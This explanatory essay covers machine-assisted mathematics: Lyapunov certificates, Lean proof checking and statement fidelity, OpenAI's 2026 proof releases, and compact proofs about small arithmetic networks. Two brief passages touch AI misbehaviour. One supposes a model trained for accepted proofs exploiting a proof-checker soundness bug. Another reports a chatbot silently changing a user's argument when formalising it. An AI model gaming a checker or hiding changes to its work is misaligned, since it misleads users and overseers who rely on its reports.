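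Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, measured how much such shortcuts matter. They ran five earlier tools on 51 systems, testing each only on those it supports. For 19 systems, at least one tool produced a certificate that met its own standards, but only 11 of these certificates passed a check of the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four were δ-sat and four failed a stricter sum-of-squares check. These eight may still be correct, but they have not been proved.

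### Separating the formula from the numbers

Alfarano and colleagues used verified answers as new training data. Adding 1,000 of them raised the success rate from 11.7% to 13.5% on new random polynomial systems with two or three equations. Others have since built formulas by reinforcement learning, or extracted them from networks trained to act as Lyapunov functions. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) argues that all these methods search locally, with no guarantee of finding the best formula, and proposes a search that aims for a global optimum.

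Fu and colleagues trained a small language model on 30,000 solved examples to list only the terms of V, such as x² or x·eˣ. A separate program then calculates the coefficients, which is much easier once the terms are fixed. This method solved 326 of the 600 systems in their test, against 141 for the 2024 transformer. When they kept the transformer's terms and recalculated its coefficients, its total rose to 263, so it had often chosen suitable terms but poor coefficients.

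Their method also solved 92 of 109 systems from published work on control, sometimes with simpler functions than the published ones. For the system x′ = −6x + 2y, y′ = 2x − 6y − 2y³, the textbook function is (−6x + 2y)² + (2x − 6y − 2y³)², and theirs is x⁴ + y⁴. The check is short:

V′ = −24x⁴ + 8x³y + 8xy³ − 24y⁴ − 8y⁶.

Since x³y + xy³ is never more than x⁴ + y⁴, V′ is at most −16(x⁴ + y⁴). The simpler function x² + y² also works, so a certificate need not be the simplest one. Fu and colleagues' totals include answers that passed only numerical checks, so they are not counts of proofs.

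Cao and colleagues applied a stricter standard. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to propose certificates for 105 problems about stability and safety, and counted a certificate only if every condition had either a definite verdict from an SMT solver or a proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Certificates for 81 problems met this standard. SMT solvers alone could confirm 59 of the 81, including only 18 of the 40 for non-polynomial systems.

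Some stable systems have no Lyapunov function that can be built from a given set of terms. Liu and Fitzsimmons, in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026), describe a stable system of two cubic equations that has no analytic Lyapunov function, even near the origin. Fu and colleagues build V from powers, exponentials, sines and cosines. Every such combination is analytic, so their method cannot find a Lyapunov function for this system.

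### From one answer to a pattern

Each exactly verified Lyapunov function proves that one system is stable. It does not prove anything about other systems, and a system may still be stable when all the network's candidates fail. Nobody has proved anything about how well the network guesses.

Alfarano and colleagues call the procedure a "black box" and suggest that the transformer may have a "super-intuition" that comes from deep understanding of the problem, but their results do not establish this. The 73% accuracy on systems made by a different method is evidence that the network does more than reverse the construction of its training examples. The experiment with recalculated coefficients suggests that it is better at choosing terms than coefficients. Neither result shows which features of the equations lead it to choose a particular term. In the knot work, mathematicians reconstructed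 an explicit concept, the natural slope, from what the network had learned, but the Lyapunov work has no counterpart to this.

A theorem about a pattern would cover a whole class of systems. One classical example is that every globally asymptotically stable linear system has a quadratic Lyapunov function. A more modest one comes from the worked example, if we replace xy with bxy, where b is any fixed number. The original V fails for some of these systems. For b = 3, at the point (3, 1), V′ is 1.6. But if we change V to ln(1 + x²) + (1 + b²/4)y², then

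V′ = −2[y² + (by/2 − s)² + s(1 − s)],

which is negative away from the origin for every b. This covers infinitely many systems at once, and it came from examining why the check worked for one of them. Alfarano and colleagues offer no such rule for the transformer's guesses, and its success rates are measurements on particular sets of systems.

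## Machine-written proofs checked by software

Just as a Lyapunov function certifies the stability of one system, a formal proof can certify a theorem that covers infinitely many cases, because software can check the proof by a fixed procedure. Formal proofs used to be rare because experts spent months or years writing each one. In 2026 language models began to write them in large numbers, often for theorems that the same models had proved. Readers can now have good reason to believe a theorem whose proof nobody has followed, but they still have to understand exactly what the theorem states.

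### How a proof assistant works

Most of this work uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains that Lean relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a link between logic and programming. Lean gives every object a type, as many programming languages do. The number 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean checks that the object has the right type, much like the check that stops a programmer from adding a number to a name.

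One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's library defines n as even if there is a number r with n = r + r. A proof that n is even is therefore a pair consisting of the number r and a proof that n = r + r. A proof of the theorem is a function that turns two such pairs into a third. It takes a number r with a proof that m = r + r and a number s with a proof that n = s + s, and returns the number r + s with a proof that m + n = (r + s) + (r + s). This equation follows from lemmas about reordering sums, which the library already contains.

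A small program called the kernel checks the proof. It confirms that every function in the proof receives inputs of the right type and that the final output has the type stated in the theorem. It can replace a defined word with its definition, and it can calculate, reducing 2 + 2 to 4 by applying the rules that define addition. If any step fails a check, the kernel rejects the proof.

People rarely write proof objects by hand. They write short commands, and other parts of Lean turn the commands into an object for the kernel. A mistake in those parts does no harm, because the kernel rejects a faulty object. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the technology company noze, points out that it also makes no difference whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the commands.

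A proof the kernel accepts can still depend on unproved assumptions or on other software. Every proof starts from axioms. Mathlib, the main Lean library, uses three standard ones, but a file can declare more, and a file that declares its own theorem as an axiom has not proved it. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem. Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which leaves every result that depends on it unproved. Some commands hand a calculation to Lean's compiler, so the reader has to trust that much larger program as well as the kernel.

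The kernel can also have bugs. In August 2026 de Moura published a post-mortem of a soundness bug, the kind that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A language model trained to get its proofs accepted might find such a bug and exploit it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is a post on Xena, the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London. Buzzard thinks that Lean code is an important signal, but that readers must run some tests on AI-written code before they rely on it.

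### Reading the statement

The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but it cannot check statement fidelity, which is whether that statement means what its readers think it means.

Subtracting natural numbers is a common source of mistakes in Lean. A Lean function must return a value of the right type for every input, so the result must also be a natural number. By convention, 3 − 5 is 0, so 3 − 5 + 5 is 5.

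The natural numbers that satisfy n² − 6n + 5 = 0 are 1 and 5, since the left side is (n − 1)(n − 5). But if the formal statement declares n to be a natural number, Lean's subtraction gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. The left side is then always at least 5, so the equation in Lean has no solutions.

| n | n² | 6n | n² − 6n + 5, ordinary | n² − 6n + 5, Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
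| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | −4 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 49 | 42 | 12 | 12 |

Lean's value is never below 5, so the kernel would accept a proof that the equation has no solutions. The theorem would be true for Lean's subtraction, but a reader who took the minus sign in its ordinary sense would draw a false conclusion. Declaring n to be an integer fixes the problem.

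A formal statement can differ from the intended one in many ways without producing an error message. Lean sets 1/0 to 0, so a formula can have a value where a reader expects none. If no object satisfies a theorem's assumptions, the theorem is easy to prove but applies to nothing. A definition may also leave out a condition that every specialist takes for granted.

To rely on a formally proved theorem, a person has to read the statement and every definition it uses, down to definitions they already trust. They can skip the proof and any definition that appears only inside it, which can save a great deal of reading. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 199-page manuscript claiming that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the formal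 statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, which leaves little room for trickery.

Even Mathlib's definition of the zeta function needs checking. The function has no value at 1, so Mathlib has to assign it one, and the theorem covers a region that includes 1. The assigned value is about −0.98, which is not 0, so the convention does no harm. Mathlib's users have also proved many known theorems about this definition, which would probably have exposed an error in it. A new definition that a model writes for a single theorem has not been tested in this way.

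### From human referees to Lean certificates

In February 2026, OpenAI tested an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. The company conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to tell whether such proofs were correct without expert review. Experts reviewed its next major result.

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, but shrinking the grid can give more. The grid points (1, 8), (8, 1), (4, 7) and (7, 4) are all at distance √65 from the origin, and changing signs gives 16 such points. If we shrink a large grid by a factor of √65, nearly every point has 16 others at distance 1, which makes about 8n pairs. Using a distance shared by more grid points gives more pairs, but the total still grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős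 conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's construction has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The coincidences in the square grid come from factorising numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers. The new construction instead uses more complicated number systems that have more symmetries.

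OpenAI's announcement does not mention a formal proof. The company sent the argument to outside mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a companion paper with nine authors. In August, OpenAI listed five papers by other researchers that build on the result. One argues that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers.

In July, OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. A graph is a set of points joined by edges. The conjecture is that if no single edge is the only link between two parts of a graph, the graph has a collection of loops that uses each edge exactly twice. For example, the faces of a cube form six square loops, and each of the 12 edges belongs to two of them.

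Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the proof as a short one that combines known methods, and reports that it "seems to have settled the question". The article mentions neither a formal proof nor a completed review. Its statement that eight well-chosen loops are always enough also illustrates the problem of fidelity in ordinary English, because it is false if taken literally. A graph made of nine separate triangles needs 18 loops, two for each triangle. Graph theorists who work on this problem usually count a whole set of loops with no shared edges as one "cycle", and by that count nine triangles need only two. Anyone writing a formal version would have to choose between these meanings, and a reader would have to notice which one they chose.

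The next release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with formal proofs. Published on 1 August, it covers sphere packing, error-correcting codes, group theory and other fields. According to OpenAI, its model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. noze examined the files and found no "sorry", no extra axioms and no use of the compiler shortcut in the ten main ones. An accompanying list identifies the formal statement of each main result, so a reader checking fidelity has 12 statements to read instead of 249 pages. The list gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that no person had yet vouched for the translation.

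### The October release

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 resulting manuscripts on 6 October, including the claimed proof of combinatorial invariance. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 families of results and special cases for another 27%.

Published counts of the formal proofs differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127 of the 372 problems, or about a third. Leech and colleagues report that 42% had a complete formal proof, and Buzzard writes that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. These figures probably measure different things, since some Lean files cover only part of a paper, and OpenAI has promised to keep adding more.

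OpenAI made the first corrections within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from it. None of the three had a proof in Lean, whose kernel catches this kind of mistake.

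OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Leech and colleagues consider such revisions normal for new mathematics. But the manuscripts also rely on one another. The claimed 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions uses two other new results from the same release, and outsiders had confirmed neither when Leech and colleagues wrote.

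Outside checking has been slow. IBTimes Australia reported that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the results. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant to him, only one of which had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but told Scientific American that some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that he is worried about the proofs without Lean code.

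Poor writing can make machine-written proofs harder to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If such a paper has a faithful Lean proof, a mathematician can use its theorem without reading the paper; otherwise, someone has to work through the text.

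OpenAI changed its approach for three further results on 26 October. One is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain searches must be. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI released the text and a Lean version together, and that three complexity theorists agreed to coordinate the review. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI also published a proof about how waves spread out, but it is withholding a 1,147-page proof in quantum field theory until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct.

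### When the Lean code and the paper differ

One of the October papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The proof came with Lean code, which the kernel accepted, but the main theorem in the Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is weaker than the conjecture.

Buzzard estimates that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have formal files that do not state the paper's main theorem (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, on Mastodon). He stresses that OpenAI never claimed that they did, and he suspects that the company published while some formalisations were incomplete. The statements in the files are true, but a reader who sees "Lean" next to the name of a famous conjecture will naturally assume that software has checked a proof of the conjecture. According to Buzzard, nobody had systematically run the necessary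 tests on the release by 12 November.

A mismatch can also occur in the middle of a proof. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down after starting from a smooth flow. The answer in the model's paper is yes, and the paper came with a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that the two arguments differ.

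One difference is in a lemma about reversing a certain kind of differentiation. In the paper, controlling m derivatives of the result requires m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version requires m + 5. Both proofs sum a convergent infinite series, and the extra derivative makes the terms of the Lean series shrink faster. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more. Elsewhere, the formal proof reaches a different bound by a different route.

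Bastounis and colleagues give an example based on a school exercise, which is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid Lean proof. The user then had a formal proof of a true theorem, but the original argument was still wrong.

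They accept that OpenAI's Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem to be correct, but they object to treating the code as a check on the written paper, whose lemmas other mathematicians may want to reuse. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

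The same paper proves that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because there is no limit to how hard it can be to resolve the ambiguities of ordinary language. This result covers all possible texts, but a specialist can still read a particular nine-line statement and decide whether it is right.

Automatic translation has also improved quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in May 2026 researchers at Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the formalisations were full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it was sound. The theorem's statement is also unusually safe to translate, since it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers.

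### Concepts that appear only inside a proof

The natural slope appears in the statement of the knot theorem, so anyone who uses the theorem has to understand the slope. A proof can also introduce concepts that are not in the theorem's statement.

The kernel can eliminate such a concept by unfolding its definition. Suppose a proof calls a number "evenish" if it is even or equal to 17. The kernel can substitute "even or equal to 17" wherever "evenish" occurs, and the proof remains valid. The kernel would check an argument about evenish numbers the same way it checks one about even numbers, even though no mathematician would want the concept "evenish". A checked proof still establishes that the concept has the properties the argument uses.

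Definitions also make proofs shorter, sometimes by a lot. Let f₁(x) be x + x, let f₂(x) be f₁(x) + f₁(x), and continue in the same way. After ten short definitions, f₁₀(x) unfolds into a sum of 1,024 copies of x. One could measure how much a definition shortens a proof. This would be some evidence that the definition is useful, but not that the concept is natural or would help with another problem.

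A good example from the October release is OpenAI's claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, published with Lean code. The conjecture implies that, on the usual assumptions of computer science, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard approximation method on many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She said the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a highly redundant way to write a message, and the test uses a few symbols to check whether the whole message is properly encoded.

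If the formal statement is faithful, the new code does what the proof needs. Moshkovitz could accept this and still doubt that the code was the right idea. She suspected there might be another proof, based on a code she considers natural. The choice between them depends on which explains more or works elsewhere. Her view may change, since she formed it after one evening with a badly written paper, but the kernel's output would not change it.

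Proof-checking software also does not identify which results are important. In December 2026, Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, relaying a report from New Scientist, described an OpenAI proof about how large a logical circuit must be to perform a calculation. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that the proof, as published, also solved a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set.

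### Novelty

A proof assistant can't be used to check whether a theorem is new, because it has no record of what mathematicians already know. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, corrected him. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions he had missed in existing papers.

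This was a useful literature search, and the solutions may all have been correct. Lean would have accepted a formal version of a correct solution whether a model had invented it or copied it. Telling the difference took Bloom's knowledge of the subject and a look at the published papers.

For the same reason, the kernel cannot settle priority disputes. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, and a Lean file contains no evidence about whether it happened.

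### Must someone understand the proof?

Philosophers and mathematicians were arguing about proofs that nobody can read long before language models could write them. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to more than a thousand cases and checked them by computer. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. Nobody could survey the computer's work, so in his view belief in the theorem rested partly on experimental evidence that a machine had run a program correctly, and accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of proof. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary genius on Mars whose colleagues accept whatever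 he says he has verified.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), which criticized the formal verification of computer programs. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read its proof, retell it, simplify it and use it in other work, and find errors along the way. They expected formal proofs to be so long and dull that nobody would discuss them, so readers would have only a computer's check to rely on.

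William Thurston, who developed much of the hyperbolic geometry behind the knot theorem, cared less about error. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that the aim of mathematicians is to advance human understanding. He thought people were uneasy about the four-colour proof because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it. He also wrote that in his early work on foliations, a topic in geometry, he proved theorems so quickly and explained his thinking so little that other people left the field.

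Formalisers have a strong answer to Tymoczko. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. Readers no longer have to trust programs written for this one problem, only a small general-purpose kernel that has also checked thousands of unrelated proofs. Unlike Simon, the kernel is open to inspection, and anyone can rerun the check or write a second checker. Belief in the theorem still depends on a machine working correctly, but belief in a long conventional proof depends on human readers, who get tired and have a poor record with very long arguments. The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, could not certify all of it after years of work. Hales then organised a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014.

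The social process that De Millo and his colleagues described also misses errors. The classification of finite simple groups fills tens of thousands of pages that mathematicians have discussed for decades. When the company Axiom Math formalised it in 2026, it reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Formal mathematics is also social, because people constantly reuse and improve the definitions in Mathlib. De Millo and his colleagues were right that nobody will retell a proof like the 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, but I think most formalisers would say they were wrong to conclude that this makes the theorem hard to believe.

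Thurston's objection is harder to answer, because formalisers mostly share his aim. They reply that checking a proof can produce understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for volunteers to formalise one of his theorems that he was not entirely sure about. Johan Commelin and others did so, and Scholze said the work had shown him what made his proof work. This reply is weaker when a model does the formalising, because Scholze learned from answering the volunteers' questions. By November 2026 Anthropic said it could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

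The 2026 results are mixed on whether machine-written proofs help mathematicians understand a problem. Bloom asked whether the unit distance proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes". He said it had shown that number theory has more to offer discrete geometry than anyone suspected. He reached that judgement after he and eight colleagues had studied the argument closely enough to write their companion paper. Aaronson wrote that, a day after the October proofs appeared, almost no human had understood any of them.

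Many mathematicians fear a larger version of the effect Thurston described in foliations. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter (titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). The medallists warned that companies that use open problems as benchmarks could shut down lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said in a lecture that October that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that blindly optimising for it now harms mathematics. Both criticisms apply even if the proofs are correct, so more Lean code would not answer them. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the October results.

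## Proofs about small networks that do arithmetic

The theorems so far have been about mathematical objects such as knots, permutations and equations, even when a network suggested or proved them, but a theorem can also be about a network itself. Once training stops, a network is a fixed list of numbers with a rule for combining them, so "this network answers at least 95% of these questions correctly" is as precise as a statement about a polynomial. Researchers have proved statements like this about a few very small networks that do arithmetic, where they know every possible input and its correct answer.

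### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 100 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

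To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues studied its weights, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. They used a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and found that the network encoded its inputs with waves of only a few frequencies. Five of these mattered for the answers: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, where k is the number of complete waves between 0 and 113. They concluded that the network uses this method:

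1. For each k, represent a as a point on a circle, k·a/113 of a full turn from the start. Do the same for b.
2. Add the two turns, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, turn back by k·c/113 of a full turn and take the cosine of the angle that remains, which is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).
4. Add up the five cosines for each c, and answer with the c that has the highest total.

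This method always gives the right answer, and the proof is easy. A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only if the angle is a whole number of turns. The cosine for k is therefore 1 only if 113 divides k(a + b − c). Since 113 is prime, it must then divide either k or a + b − c. It doesn't divide k, which is between 1 and 112, so it divides a + b − c, which means c is the correct answer. Every cosine is 1 for the correct c and less than 1 for any other, so the correct c has the highest total.

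The proof depends on 113 being prime. On a clock with 12 hours, the wave with k = 4 gives a score of 1 to the correct answer, but also to answers that are off by 3, 6 or 9, because 4 × 3 = 12.

A single k would be enough for the proof, but the margin between right and wrong answers would be tiny. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. With all five waves and equal weights, the right answer scores 5, and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, score about 2.6. A network needs this larger margin because its arithmetic is never exact.

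### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is about the formula, which the network only approximates. Nanda and colleagues support their interpretation of the network with experiments. The five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple expression in a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with the expressions did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's loss (a measure of its error) much higher, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because the remaining 5% of the variance and the other 79 neurons could matter for some inputs.

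The evidence also has to rule out other methods that give the right answers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above "the Clock" and reports that networks with a similar structure often use a different one, "the Pizza". For each k, the Pizza finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two points on the circle. The midpoint's direction from the centre is either half the combined turn or directly opposite to that, and doubling the angle gives the combined turn in both cases. The score for c is the Clock's cosine multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(πk(a − b)/113)|. Since 113 is odd, the two points are never exactly opposite each other, so this distance is never 0 and the proof for the Clock also works for the Pizza.

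Proving that a method is correct doesn't show that a network uses it, but researchers can tell the Clock and Pizza methods apart by the scores a network gives to possible answers. In the Clock, the right answer gets the same score for every pair of inputs, while in the Pizza it gets a lower score when the points representing the two inputs are nearly opposite each other.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If so, whether two networks use the same method depends partly on how abstractly we describe their methods.

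Other theoretical work is about training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how two-layer networks come to use Fourier waves when they start from random weights. A result like this can explain why such networks are common, but understanding a particular network still requires examining its weights.

### Testing every input

Anyone can prove the accuracy of the network that adds modulo 113 without any of this, by running it on all 12,769 pairs and checking its answers. If every answer is right, the record of the calculation is a proof that the network is correct in every case. This works because the number of possible inputs is finite, unlike the number of knots. The computer rounds numbers as it calculates, so strictly the theorem is about the network with that rounding.

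This proof neither uses nor provides an explanation. It would work equally well for a network that had memorised a table of 12,769 answers.

Exhaustive testing also quickly becomes impractical. Checking a network that adds four numbers modulo 113 instead of two would require 163 million tests, and each further number would multiply that total by 113. Someone who understood how the network added should not have to test every combination.

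### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to evaluate explanations. They argue that a good explanation of a network should make it possible to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with less computation than testing every input.

Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is an ordinary mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any network of a particular design, never returns a number above that network's accuracy. The second is the record of running the program on one network. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. They also measure how tight the bound is, meaning how close the proven figure is to the true accuracy. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation,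 but the bound is worthless (researchers call such a bound vacuous). Testing every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation.

Their networks receive K numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. Most of the experiments use K = 4, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, about the most they could test exhaustively. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

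Attention gives each number in the input a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In these networks, each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. If the input is 62, 62, 63, 62, the 63 gets about 53% of the weight and the three 62s share the rest, so the network outputs 63 by a narrow margin. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16,777,216 inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

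Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. One relies only on the output being a weighted average of what the network copies, plus a small contribution from the last number. For example, in the input 5, 9, 30, 12, the effect of the 5 and the 9 together lies between the effect of two 5s and the effect of two 9s. Roughly, if the network is right on inputs such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore only has to consider combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), however long the input is.

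The shortest proofs consider only pairs of numbers. Because numbers well below the largest get very little attention, these proofs can treat them as a group and assume the worst case. The proofs also check different parts of the network separately, which saves work but loosens the bound.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
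| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking parts separately loosens the bound because the proof adds up each part's worst case, even if those worst cases can't happen together. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10 to the margin when some number is small and 0 when it is large, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but the two minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by averaging out the predictable part of one contribution and adding it to the other before taking the minimums. As the last two rows show, this doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

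The bounds also reflect how well the explanation fits each network. For strategies that assume attention depends only on the size of the number, the bound tended to be tighter for networks where this was more nearly true, even though the proofs were equally long. Gross and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit of the explanation accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds. They also acknowledge that the proofs gave no really new insight into the networks.

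### Errors without a pattern

Every explanation of a trained network leaves out small deviations, which are the main obstacle to compact proofs. The attention pattern in these networks comes from multiplying several matrices. Each matrix is close to a simple structure, with a small error left over. When Gross and colleagues multiplied the matrices out, the errors stayed small. But a proof that saves computation by skipping this multiplication has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. This gave a limit orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound was useless.

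If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is typically around 10, but it could be as high as 100. Extra layers make the worst case larger, because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. If every layer could triple an error in the worst case, ten layers could multiply it by 59,049.

A tighter proof would need a reason why the errors cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason that a person could understand. A better explanation of the network would not help then, because the existing one would already cover everything about the network that has a pattern.

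### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers have used compact proofs in a disagreement about networks that learn to combine permutations. Combining two permutations means carrying out one rearrangement and then another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer on the 120 permutations of five items. There are 14,400 ordered pairs, and the order usually affects the result. Adding numbers modulo 113 is a simpler task of the same kind, since both tasks combine elements of what mathematicians call a group.

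Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks use representation theory, in which matrices stand for the members of a group. One can write a permutation of five items as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, and multiplying two matrices combines their permutations. To score a possible answer c, one multiplies the matrices for a, b and the reverse of c, and adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum, called the trace, is the number of items that end up where they started. It is 5 if c is the right answer and at most 3 otherwise, because a permutation that moves anything moves at least two items.

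They report that the network they studied most closely uses a slightly smaller 4 × 4 version of these tables and a rule about whether a permutation is even or odd. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), so the Fourier method is a special case. In the network trained on permutations, the traces of the two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%.

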